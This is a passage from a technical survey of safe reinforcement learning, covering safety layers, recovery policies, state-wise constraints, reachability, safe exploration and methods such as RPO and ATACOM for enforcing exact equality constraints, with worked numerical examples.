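A memoryless policy chooses b at s₃ with the same probability q whether the agent came from s₁ or s₂. The expected cost from s₁ is then γq, which must be zero, so the agent can never choose b and earns nothing. A policy with memory can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, which meets every limit and gives an expected reward of γ/2.

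Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if an approximate answer is enough and small violations are allowed. The proof uses a logic puzzle in which a player must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each variable becomes a state, and the agent's action there sets the variable to true or false. A memoryless agent has to act the same way in that state whichever condition led it there, so finding a good policy amounts to solving the puzzle.

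The problem is easier when the agent has memory. Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds the pairs of expected future reward and cost that a feasible policy can achieve from each state. It starts with a square that contains every conceivable pair and repeatedly removes those that no combination of actions and later pairs can produce. The agent then only has to remember one target pair, which it updates after each step. In the example, the target at s₃ is (0, 0) after s₁ and (1, 1) after s₂.

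The algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid and finds a policy with a reward within ε of the best and a cost at most δ above each limit. For a fixed γ, its running time is polynomial in the problem size, 1/ε and 1/δ. That can still be very long, because with γ = 0.99 and ε = δ = 0.1, the grid has about 160 billion points per state. The published program avoids checking every point, and the paper demonstrates it on a problem with 4 states and 5 actions. The algorithm needs a known model, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of different costs.

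### What each limit allows at a single state

The table assumes that costs are never negative and that the limits are above zero.

| Limit | Violation at a single state | Known model |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR or Cantelli bound | rarer on average | not needed |
| Chance constraint on the run | rarer on average | needed for the exact solution |
| Budget on every run or at every moment | possible until the budget runs out | needed to plan without trial and error |
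| Peak cost in every reachable state | excluded above the limit | not needed for the learned version, which limits only an expected peak |
| Expected cost after every history | limited from each state the agent reaches | needed |

If the permitted cost or probability of a violation is zero, all of these requirements rule out violations completely, so they are equivalent to an ordinary budget of zero. None of the trained policies reliably met that budget on the harder navigation tasks.

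## Do methods that act at each step, but learn the cost, do better?

Methods that act at each step but learn the cost usually break the constraint less often than methods with a budget, and in a few simple simulations one of them never broke it during training. But each check relies on something the agent has learned, so an error in what it learned can lead to a violation. Methods that guarantee safety at every step need extra knowledge, such as a safe policy to start from.

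### Correcting each action with a learned slope

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer to the end of the policy, which changes any action that would push a measured quantity over its limit. One of their examples is a data centre whose temperatures must always stay below a threshold.

Let c(s) be the current reading and C its limit. The method assumes that the next reading depends on the action in a straight line:

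c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

A neural network outputs g(s), which contains one slope for each component of the action. The slopes can differ between states. The researchers train the network by minimising the squared error of its predictions on recorded single steps.

If the policy proposes an action μ, the layer finds the nearest action that meets the limit:

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

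If μ breaks the limit, the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs along g. The answer therefore has the form a = μ − λg, and substituting it into c + g·a = C gives

λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C)/(g·g)).

Chow and colleagues use the same projection in their Lyapunov method, but they use it to limit the expected future cost instead of the next reading.

Suppose a server room is at 26 degrees, the limit is 27, and the action sets the computing load and the cooling. Each unit of load adds 2 degrees by the next reading and each unit of cooling removes 1, so g = (2, −1). The policy proposes (1.5, 0.5), which would bring the room to 28.5 degrees. Then λ = 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the corrected action is (0.9, 0.8), which is predicted to bring the room to 27 degrees.

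If a unit of load actually adds 2.5 degrees, the room reaches 26 + 2.25 − 0.8 = 27.45 degrees. The correction stops exactly at the limit, so it leaves no margin for error. A designer could instead use a limit of 26.5 in the formula, which would make the action (0.7, 0.9) and bring the true temperature to 26.85. But if a unit of load adds 3 degrees, the room still exceeds the original limit, reaching 27.2.

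With several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and makes only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one constraint is active, but it can fail in a corner. Suppose a robot at (0.8, 0.8) has walls at 1 in both directions and would move by (0.4, 0.3) without correction. The layer corrects only the first component, so the robot ends up at (1.0, 1.1), beyond the second wall. Dalal and colleagues found that corners caused no trouble in their tasks. For other systems, they suggest treating the smaller of two distances as a single signal. A quadratic-programming solver could also handle all the limits together, but it would take more computation.

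The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. The agent with the layer committed no violations in any of the ten training runs on each task. When the agent was instead penalised for approaching the walls, many episodes ended in a violation. Only the agent with the safety layer learned the spaceship tasks.

These conditions were favourable, because the physics was deterministic and the layer began correcting the ball's movements when the ball was a tenth of the room's width from a wall. The violation count also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to collect training data for each task. Those episodes ended whenever the agent broke a limit. Accurate predictions did not ensure safety. When each training episode repeated one random action, the learned slopes were more accurate but the layer was less effective than when the actions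 varied.

In tests on other simulated robots, *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* found that the safety layer did not bring the cost close to zero. The paper attributes this to highly nonlinear dynamics, which make the straight-line model inaccurate.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

The safety layer looks one step ahead. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, look further ahead with a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

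Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q_risk(s′,a′)],

where c is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. One policy learns the task and ignores safety. If the estimated risk of its proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, a recovery policy trained to reduce the risk acts instead.

The discount factor γ and the threshold ε determine how early the recovery policy takes control. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to occur in k steps has a risk of 0.9^k. If ε = 0.1, the recovery policy takes control 21 steps before the violation, which may be too late for a heavy vehicle.

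When the recovery policy replaces the task policy's action, the task policy learns from the outcome as if the agent had taken the original action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

The critic also needs examples of violations before training starts. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected them by steering the agent into obstacles. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but performance fell sharply with fewer.

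Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Their method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a real surgical research robot. But the ratio doesn't measure the total number of violations, since 2,000 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 200 successes with 10.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. So the critic had usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor at that point instead.

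### A multiplier for every state

Ma and colleagues, who require the expected future cost to be within d from every feasible starting state, replace the single Lagrange multiplier with a network that gives a multiplier λ(s) for each state. Their feasible actor-critic (FAC) trains the policy to maximise

Q(s,a) − λ(s) × (Q_C(s,a) − d),

so it can weigh cost heavily near an obstacle and ignore it in open space.

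In theory, λ(s) falls to zero where the expected cost is below the limit and settles at a finite value where the constraint binds. If no policy can meet the limit, as when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop, λ(s) grows without bound. The network's output can therefore also be used to identify infeasible states. In practice, this requires a threshold above which λ(s) is treated as infinite, and Ma and colleagues used 2.

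They tested FAC on two Safety Gym tasks where at most 10 per cent of steps were allowed to be unsafe. They called an episode dangerous if it exceeded that limit. Each entry gives the number of dangerous episodes in 100 tests, the average share of unsafe steps at the end of training, and the reward.

| Method | PointButton | CarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| FAC | 3; 6.4%; 17.1 | 8; 6.1%; 7.5 |
| CPO | 73; 13.2%; 25.7 | 77; 16.7%; 18.6 |
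| TRPO-Lagrangian | 52; 10.5%; 18.8 | 69; 12.3%; 12.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 66; 11.1%; 20.5 | 47; 9.8%; 11.0 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the average limit on CarGoal, but almost half of its test episodes were dangerous. Ma and colleagues also sampled individual states while training TRPO-Lagrangian on PointButton. About half of these states had an expected future cost above the limit, even when the average met it.

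FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes, but part of the improvement probably comes from its lower average cost. A method designed to average exactly 10 per cent should exceed 10 per cent in roughly half of its episodes. Comparing FAC with an ordinary multiplier method with a limit of 6 per cent would have been more informative. An episode of 1,000 steps could also contain 100 unsafe steps without counting as dangerous.

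Oscillation is harder to control when a network learns a multiplier for every state, because a change to the network's weights can alter the multipliers of many states at once. Ma and colleagues delay training the multiplier network until the cost is close to its limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the standard update causes severe oscillations and proposes a more stable one. The new method adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term, as CSPO does. It also computes target values for the multipliers and trains the network to match them by supervised learning.

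The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the method then finds the best policy for the constrained problem. In its experiments, the method was safer and earned more reward than existing ones, and its multipliers reliably identified risky states. These results make state-wise multipliers more practical, but the proof does not guarantee any limit on violations before training converges.

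### Limiting the largest cost in a run

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO) limits the expected value of the largest cost in a run. The usual methods work with sums of costs, so they don't apply directly to a maximum. SCPO therefore includes the largest cost so far in the state and counts only increases in that maximum. If the costs are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the increases are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5.

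The agent can then use an update like CPO's. With D for the increases, H for the length of the run and w for the limit, each new policy has to satisfy

J_D(π) + E[A_D] + 2(H + 1) × ε × √(δ/2) ≤ w.

The last term on the left covers the prediction error, which CPO's practical version leaves out. If every estimate is exact, every new policy meets the limit. On one task, the predicted values were only about 0.001 above the true ones, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. However, the experiments used a limit of zero, and an update can then have no feasible solution. In that case, SCPO takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

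Like the learned limit on peak cost, this limit applies to an average over runs. The delivery vehicle has only one cost per trip, so a limit of 2.5 lets it take route B on a quarter of trips, as the ordinary budget does. If each violation costs 1, the expected maximum is the probability that a run contains any violation, so the limit works like a chance constraint and does not discourage a second violation in the same run.

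SCPO brought the cost close to zero on most of the simulated robots, while CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, FAC and two methods that correct actions did not. On the humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because its cautious detours made the episodes longer. The paper acknowledges that violations can still happen once a policy is in use.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, also take the variance of the largest cost into account. If m is its mean and v its variance, they require

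m + kv ≤ w.

Canary applies Cantelli's inequality to the total cost to show that at least a fraction 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1) of runs then stay within w, where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. With k = 30, the guaranteed share is 90 per cent if ψ = 0.01, but only 8 per cent if ψ = 0.0001. The designer therefore needs to know ψ, which may be tiny if some policy behaves very consistently. The method had fewer violations than existing methods on simulated robots, but its guarantee applies to the share of runs and does not cover each state.

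### Estimating whether a safe future exists

Reachability methods ask what the worst cost will be from the current state onwards. In a deterministic system, this value satisfies

F(s) = max(C(s), F(s′)).

The car in the earlier example needs 40 metres to stop. Let C be how far it has gone past an obstacle, with negative values before it gets there. At 30 metres from the obstacle, C is −30, but even with full braking the car would overshoot by 10 metres, so F is at least 10. The state is already infeasible, although the car has not yet reached the obstacle.

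At the start of a run, F equals the sum of the increases that SCPO counts. Zhao and colleagues argue that the sum is easier to analyse than the maximum, because using the maximum makes it hard to bound how far a new policy could exceed its limit. They know of no learning method based on reachability that has such a bound.

RESPO, the method of Ganai and colleagues, extends the idea to environments with randomness. It learns to estimate the probability that the policy will reach a violation from each state. In feasible states, where a violation-free policy exists, RESPO maximises reward while requiring zero expected future cost. In infeasible states, it minimises future violations and guides the agent back towards a feasible state. Ganai and colleagues prove that training converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for this problem. A network that has not converged can still misclassify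 an infeasible state as feasible.

### Marking unsafe actions for good

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, point out that finding out whether an action is safe can be easier than finding the best one. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions, where each step either causes damage or doesn't. The agent keeps a table of all pairs of state and action, and marks a pair as unsafe if

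- the action causes damage, or
- it leads to a state where every action already has a mark.

The marks spread backwards from the damage. Suppose a car is so close to an obstacle that it will crash whatever it does. The agent eventually marks every action in that state, then marks the earlier actions that led to it. It never marks a safe state-action pair by mistake, and never tries a marked pair again.

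The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) × (|S||A|/ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1),

where L is the longest delay before damage can show and ρ is the smallest positive transition probability. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, ρ = 0.001 and L = 10, this is about a billion. The same number bounds how often the agent is expected to try an unsafe pair. Castellano and colleagues say that the bound is loose, but it is finite, whereas a policy that stays within a positive budget can go on causing damage forever.

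The agent cannot tell when it has found the last unsafe pair. The table is complete with 95 per cent probability after about four times as many samples, but calculating that number requires L and ρ. The analysis also assumes that the agent can sample any unmarked pair on demand.

In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to avoid the walls and an obstacle in a square room. The researchers divided its states and actions into 28,224 pairs, and the robot took two million episodes to fill in the table of these pairs. An agent that then used only unmarked actions reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. An ordinary agent succeeded in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 training episodes and did no better after 50,000. These training counts exclude the two million episodes used to fill in the table.

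In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues extend the idea to agents that can tolerate some damage. They calculate the smallest damage budget that makes each action safe:

k(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [damage(s,a,s′) + min over a′ of k(s′,a′)],

where the damage term is 1 if damage is possible on that transition and 0 otherwise. If an action may cause one unit of damage and the agent may then be unable to avoid another, k is 2. An agent that can tolerate only one more unit has to choose something else. The calculation depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are.

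### Staying safe while learning

An agent that knows nothing about its environment may break the constraint with its first action. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that no method can guarantee hard safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, assume such knowledge and prove that their algorithm meets the limit at every step of every episode, with a probability that the designer can choose. The agent has to know

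- a safe way to act from start to finish, with a known cost at each step,
- every state that could follow each state and action, though not the probabilities,
- a set of features in which both the costs and the transition probabilities are linear.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. It permits an action only if the highest plausible cost is within the limit for every possible next state, and each of those states also has a permitted action. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the estimated cost of an action is 0.4, give or take 0.15. The cost could be 0.55, so the algorithm forbids the action until more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.1. Requiring a permitted action in every possible next state keeps the agent out of situations like that of the car with too little room to brake.

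Shi and colleagues also show that the average loss of reward per episode shrinks to zero if similar choices have similar rewards and consequences. Learning takes longer when the known behaviour has only a small safety margin below the limit. If that margin is Δ and each episode has H steps, any safe algorithm must lose a total reward of at least H/(24Δ²) over enough episodes. For 50 steps, this minimum is about 208 with a margin of 0.1 and 833 with a margin of 0.05.

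*ActSafe* (2024) guarantees safe exploration with continuous states and actions. The agent learns a model of its environment, keeps a set of policies that should be safe despite the model's errors, and explores with those whose outcomes are most uncertain. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which in effect requires them to be smooth enough. On harder tasks, including Safety Gym tasks with camera images, a scaled-up version had significantly fewer violations but did not eliminate them.

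### What a learned certificate covers

A safety certificate is a function B that proves a policy safe if it meets three conditions:

- B(s) is positive at every unsafe state.
- B(s) is zero or negative at every starting state.
- From any state where B(s) is zero or negative, the policy can reach only states where this is also true.

The agent then starts where B is not positive and cannot leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A neural network can learn B, but training checks the conditions only at sampled states. The proof fails if the third condition is false at even one state the agent can reach.

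Checking a condition on a grid of points can show that it also holds between them. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at some point, and the quantity being checked changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the condition holds everywhere within 0.05 of that point. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, 10 points per coordinate are enough, which is 100 points for two coordinates and a trillion for twelve. The method also needs a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and Dalal and colleagues warn that a neural network may not have a reasonable one. Checking the third condition also requires a reliable model of the dynamics.

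Even a perfectly accurate check can't prevent a violation once no safe action is left. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its safety layer acts every tenth of a second but checks only whether the next position is clear. The car moves 2 metres per step, so the layer first intervenes about 2 metres from the obstacle, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. The layer would instead have to keep the distance to the obstacle greater than the stopping distance, and a designer can specify that limit in advance only if they know how hard the car can brake.

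## Why can these methods not enforce an exact equality, and what does a known formula change?

Methods that learn from sampled costs can bring a quantity close to a required value, but they can't keep it exactly equal to that value, because their estimates contain errors and an equality allows none. If the designer has a formula for the constraint, the agent can choose some parts of its action freely and calculate the rest so that the equality holds.

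### Two inequalities in place of one equality

Most safe reinforcement learning methods accept only upper limits. To apply them to an equality f = 0, a designer can replace the equality with f ≤ 0 and −f ≤ 0, as Ding and colleagues did when they tested earlier methods. Both inequalities hold only if f is zero, so the pair is mathematically equivalent to the equality.

When the equality f = 0 is written as two limits, f ≤ 0 and −f ≤ 0, no policy can satisfy both strictly, so theorems that assume a strictly feasible policy no longer apply. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ also lose their upper bound, because the total penalty, λ₁f − λ₂f = (λ₁ − λ₂)f, depends only on their difference. For example, if λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1 are correct, so are λ₁ = 102 and λ₂ = 101.

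This problem is minor for an equality on an expected total, which the linear program can include as one more row when the problem is finite and the model is known. But such an equality is rarely what the designer needs, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for the speeding car. If customers demand 100 megawatts and a policy generates 110 half the time and 90 the other half, the average of f is zero, but supply never matches demand.

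Using the absolute error |f| as the cost prevents the cancellation. The average cost of this policy is then 10, and a budget of zero requires the equality to hold with probability 1. But a policy that explores with random actions can't meet that budget. For example, if two forces must sum to zero, the permitted pairs form a line in the plane of all pairs. A line has no area, so a policy that adds independent normal noise to each force satisfies the equality with probability zero.

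Allowing a small tolerance helps only a little. Suppose the averages of the two forces sum to exactly zero and the noise on each force has a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of the forces is then within 0.001 of zero on only about one step in 180. To stay within that tolerance on 99 per cent of steps, the noise would have to be about 360 times smaller. The agent could explore more widely if its noise always moved the two forces by equal and opposite amounts, but it would have to know the formula to do that.

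Removing the noise after training does not correct errors in what the agent has learned. With an inequality, a designer can compensate for these errors by aiming for a stricter limit, such as 26.5 degrees instead of 27. This does not work for an equality f = 0, which is equivalent to the two inequalities f ≤ 0 and f ≥ 0. Tightening both by 0.5 gives f ≤ −0.5 and f ≥ 0.5, which no action can satisfy.

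### Solving for part of the action

Ding and colleagues base their method, Reduced Policy Optimization (RPO), on the generalized reduced gradient method, a classical way to solve optimization problems with nonlinear constraints. If an action has n components and must satisfy k equalities, only n − k components are free. The policy network outputs those, and an equation solver calculates the other k.

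If two forces must satisfy a₁ + a₂ = 0 and the network outputs a₁ = 3, the solver returns a₂ = −3. The equality therefore holds from the first step of training, even if the network's output is still random.

The network still has to learn how its choice affects the calculated force. With J_B for the derivatives of the equalities with respect to the chosen components and J_N for those with respect to the calculated ones,

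da_N/da_B = −J_N⁻¹ J_B.

Both derivatives are 1 here, so raising a₁ by one unit lowers a₂ by one unit. Suppose the critic predicts that each unit of a₁ adds 2 to the future reward and each unit of a₂ adds 0.5. The correct gradient for a₁ is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Performance was worse when the researchers gave the critic only the chosen components, so that it had to learn this effect itself.

The equalities limit which components the solver can calculate. If one equality involves only a₁, the solver has to calculate a₁, because the network would almost never output the exact value required. Ding and colleagues first remove redundant equalities, then match each remaining one with a different component that appears in it. A nonlinear equality may also have several solutions or none for the calculated component once the others are set. If a₁² + a₂² = 1, then a₁ = 0.6 allows a₂ to be 0.8 or −0.8,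 and a₁ = 1.2 leaves no real solution.

The result may still break an inequality. RPO repairs this in small steps along the surface where the equalities hold. Suppose a₁ may not exceed 2. Lowering a₁ alone would change (3, −3) to (2, −3), and the sum would no longer be zero. RPO instead changes both forces together. With a step size of 0.25, it moves from (3, −3) through (2.75, −2.75), (2.5, −2.5) and (2.25, −2.25) to (2, −2).

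These steps reduce the plain sum of the violations. Reducing the sum of squares would be a poor choice because each step would remove only a fixed proportion of the violation, so it would never reach zero. With a step size of 0.01 and an inequality of slope 1, a violation of 1 would still be 0.13 after 100 steps, whereas reducing the plain sum would eliminate it in the same number of steps.

If the equalities are linear, the steps preserve them exactly. If they define a curved surface, each straight step moves slightly off it. On the circle a₁² + a₂² = 1, a step of length 0.1 along the tangent from (0.6, 0.8) leads to (0.68, 0.74), where the sum of squares is 1.01. Covering the same distance in 100 steps of 0.001 reduces the error in this sum from 0.01 to about 0.0001. Ding and colleagues recommend a step size below 0.001 for nonlinear equalities, which makes large repairs slow.

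RPO therefore also trains the network to propose actions that need little repair. It penalises inequality violations in the proposed action, before any repair, with a separate weight for each inequality. The weights can only rise. Like P3O's penalty, this one is exact if the weights are large enough, which here means that each weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier that any state requires.

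The algorithm as described repeats the repair steps until every inequality holds. The version in the experiments stopped after at most 10 steps in training and 50 in evaluation, so an action could reach the environment before the repair was complete.

### What the experiments found

Ding and colleagues built three simulated tasks, because existing benchmarks had no hard equalities.

- In Safe CartPole, two forces act on a cart with a pole balanced on it. Their vertical components must cancel, and their combined horizontal force must stay within a range.
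- In Spring Pendulum, two forces hold a ball upright on the end of a spring, and the length of the spring must not change.
- In the power-grid task, an agent runs a network with 14 nodes, 5 generators and 5 batteries. It has 28 nonlinear equalities, which balance power at every node, and 58 limits on individual values.

In the grid task, 42 values can vary, so the 28 equalities leave the network only 14 to choose.

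The table shows each run's reward and largest single-step equality violation, averaged over ten evaluation runs. Both SAC rows use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. "SAC with penalties" includes RPO's adjustable penalties but not its equation solver or repair steps.

| Method | Safe CartPole | Spring Pendulum | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20.1; 0.039 | 15.5; 0.727 | −10.3; 0.441 |
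| CUP | 63.9; 0.534 | 0.9; 9.590 | −5.8; 0.487 |
| Safety Layer | 53.8; 1.710 | 1.1; 3.913 | −24.1; 11.470 |
| SAC with penalties | 40.5; 0.049 | 149.7; 0.008 | −19.5; 0.191 |
| RPO with SAC | 200.0; 0.000 | 182.4; 0.000 | 42.1; 0.000 |

RPO had the highest reward and the smallest equality violation on every task. A second version of RPO, built on a different learning algorithm, did about equally well. All the other methods exceeded the paper's tolerance of 0.001 on every task, although SAC with penalties came fairly close on Spring Pendulum.

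On the power grid task, RPO slightly violated some of the inequalities. The largest violation at a single step averaged 0.0003 with SAC, which is within the tolerance, but the figure for a whole episode was 0.0046. The other methods had no inequality violations. Each inequality limits a single value, so a squashing function on the network's output can keep every value within its range. RPO can do this only for the values that the network chooses. The values that the solver calculates may fall outside their ranges and need repair.

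### How much of the advantage comes from the formula?

RPO's solver uses the exact formula for every equality, while CPO and CUP learn about the constraint from costs. The experiments therefore show how valuable the formula is, but not that RPO is a better way to learn when no formula is available.

In Safe CartPole, one force points 30 degrees below the horizontal and the other 60 degrees above it, so their vertical components cancel only if the second force is 0.577 times the first. When the solver calculates the second force from this rule, the agent has to choose only the first, and the task is close to ordinary pole balancing. CPO has to learn the rule while it learns to balance the pole. It could also satisfy the equality by applying no force and letting the pole fall, which may be why its violation was small but its reward was very low. The test would have been more informative if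 CPO had been given the same solver.

Comparing the two SAC rows is fairer, because both methods use the same learning algorithm and penalties. On Spring Pendulum, the version with penalties alone earned 82 per cent of RPO's reward, and its violation was about 90 times smaller than CPO's, so much of RPO's lead over CPO on that task comes from the learning algorithm and the penalties. The solver and repair steps made a much larger difference on the other two tasks.

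In the first two tasks, the equalities are linear in the action once the state is known, so they can be solved exactly. Only the grid task requires numerical approximation. Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated straight-line approximation, was sometimes unstable there, so Ding and colleagues built a two-stage solver for the grid that first finds the voltages and then calculates the remaining generation. They acknowledge that such solvers may require knowledge of the application. Training on the grid took about 80 minutes for RPO with SAC, compared with 15 for SAC with penalties and 5 for CPO.

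RPO's formulas can depend only on the current state and action. Ding and colleagues note that a limit on the next state can be written this way if the transitions are deterministic, but the designer also has to know the transitions. Spring Pendulum relies on such a conversion. Its equality concerns how fast the spring's length will be changing after the action, and the formula includes the ball's mass and the spring's stiffness.

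An error in those numbers causes an error in the constraint. Suppose the ball is at rest directly above the pivot, the spring is at its natural length and the formula assumes a mass of 1 kilogram. The solver returns an upward force of 9.81 newtons. If the real mass is 1.05 kilograms, the ball weighs 10.30 newtons, so the spring starts to shorten even though the violation calculated from the formula is zero.

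If the next state includes continuous random noise, no method can enforce an exact equality on it, because the action is chosen before the noise occurs and so cannot cancel it.

### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

The earlier *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) moves each proposed action to the nearest permitted one, as the learned safety layer does. But its constraints come from known formulas, and they can include linear equalities as well as inequalities. If two forces must sum to zero and the network proposes (3, −2), OptLayer changes them to (2.5, −2.5). If the first force also may not exceed 2, it changes them to (2, −2). OptLayer handles all the constraints together with a quadratic-programming solver, so it doesn't fail where two limits meet.

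Pham and colleagues wanted robots to learn without violating any constraints. In a simulated reaching task, they first tried penalties for collisions. With a small penalty, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with a large one, it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. They then used OptLayer to train an industrial arm to reach targets around obstacles, in simulation and in the real world.

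The robot's actions were changes in its joint angles, so a limit on a joint's next position is a linear limit on the action. For example, if a joint is at 85 degrees and its limit is 90, the action may add at most 5 degrees. This assumes that the joint moves as commanded. Bouvier points out that the method needs a precise model of the robot's dynamics, which reinforcement learning usually lacks.

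Projection can also make learning harder, because different proposals can lead to the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study this effect, which they call action aliasing, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the example with two forces, both (3, −2) and (4, −1) become (2.5, −2.5). This is harmless with a linear equality alone, because the proposals differ only in a direction in which the executed action can't move.

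Adding an inequality can remove the learning signal. Suppose the first force may not exceed 2, the best pair is (1, −1) and the network proposes (5, −5). The robot executes (2, −2), as it would for (5.1, −5.1) or (4.9, −4.9). The gradient through the projection is therefore zero, and the network does not learn to lower the first force. RPO avoids this particular problem because its penalty applies to the proposal before repair.

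Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a projection. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, so the critic has to learn its effect from data. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy and calculates gradients through it. With a deterministic policy, the first did better on three of four tasks, and several runs of the second failed to converge. After the researchers added penalties for the distance between the proposed and executed actions, the second always did at least as well as the first, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. They also prove that the two produce identical updates for a common type of algorithm with random policies.

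The projection always has a unique answer because the permitted actions are assumed to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted actions is also permitted. Every state where the projection is used must also have at least one permitted action. For example, if customers demand 200 megawatts and the generators can supply only 150, no action can meet the demand, so the projection has no answer.

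Whole-number decisions need a further step. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (Helm, Doerr and colleagues, 2026) covers production planning where products compete for limited materials and capacity. The method projects the network's proposal onto the known linear limits, then converts the result to whole numbers without breaking them. In networks of 40 items, costs were up to 15.3 per cent lower than with a leading inventory rule. Training diverged when Helm and colleagues ignored the gradient through the projection, whereas Markgraf and colleagues often got better results by ignoring it. One likely reason is that Helm and colleagues train with gradients that pass through the whole simulated trajectory, so omitting the projection's gradient distorts the rest.

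Some constraints are simple enough that no solver is needed. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, limit how far each robot joint's command can change in one step. If R is the largest permitted change in the chosen direction and u is the network's output, the new command is

a = a_previous + R × u/√(1 + u²).

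The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so every output gives a permitted command. For a joint at 0.5 with a step limit of 0.2 and an upper bound of 0.6, R is 0.1 for upward movement, and u = 1 gives a command of 0.571. The guarantee covers only the commands, not what happens afterwards, so it requires only the manufacturer's limits and no model of the robot's movement. The method treats each joint separately, so it can't enforce an equality that links several joints.

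### Keeping future states within a known limit

Meeting a limit at the current step doesn't ensure that a permitted action will exist later, as in the braking example. Methods that protect future states therefore need some knowledge of how the system moves.

ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", turns inequalities into equalities and then moves only along the resulting surface. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, add a slack variable μ to each inequality k(s) ≤ 0, which gives

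k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

For a robot at position 0.8 metres with a wall at 1 metre, k is −0.2 and the slack is 0.2. If the robot moves towards the wall, the slack must shrink by the distance it moves. ATACOM makes the slack change more slowly as the slack approaches zero. For example, if the slack can shrink by at most its own size per second, a robot 0.2 metres from the wall can approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a robot 0.1 metres away at no more than 0.1. The agent can choose any action in these new coordinates without reaching the wall.

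Liu and colleagues extend ATACOM to equalities, which need no slack variable because they already define a surface. They assume that the constraint formulas are smooth and describe a region where the robot can remain safe, and that the dynamics are known and linear in the action. A later paper, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also describes ATACOM as relying on knowledge of the dynamics and constraints.

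Liu and colleagues prove that violations are bounded if disturbances are bounded. This does not rule out violations, so an equality may hold only approximately on a real robot. Their robot kept learning while it played air hockey on a real table, whereas earlier work with ATACOM had used real robots only to run policies trained beforehand.

POLICEd RL needs less knowledge of the dynamics but handles a narrower kind of constraint. Bouvier describes it as enforcing an affine constraint, one with a flat boundary, when the environment is deterministic but the agent has no equations for it. The original method works only if the action directly affects how fast the constrained quantity changes. For example, it can enforce a limit on a car's speed, because the accelerator directly affects how fast the speed changes, but not a limit on the car's position, which the accelerator affects only through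 speed.

*Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the guarantee to such delayed effects. The method makes the policy affine in a region around the unsafe set and uses this region to slow the system before it reaches the boundary. The paper tests it on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. The guarantee keeps the system on one side of a boundary, so it doesn't provide a way to hold a quantity at an exact value.

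*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses the problem of a car that detects an obstacle too late to stop. Its method, PS2-RL, starts with a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. It then trains a backup policy to return the system to that region quickly from other states. Before each action, the method simulates the backup policy from the current state, and a projection layer permits only actions that keep a safe return possible.

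The method doesn't require a proof that the learned backup policy works everywhere. If the policy can't return safely from some state, the method detects this in simulation and excludes that state. A poor backup policy therefore makes the agent more cautious without making it unsafe.

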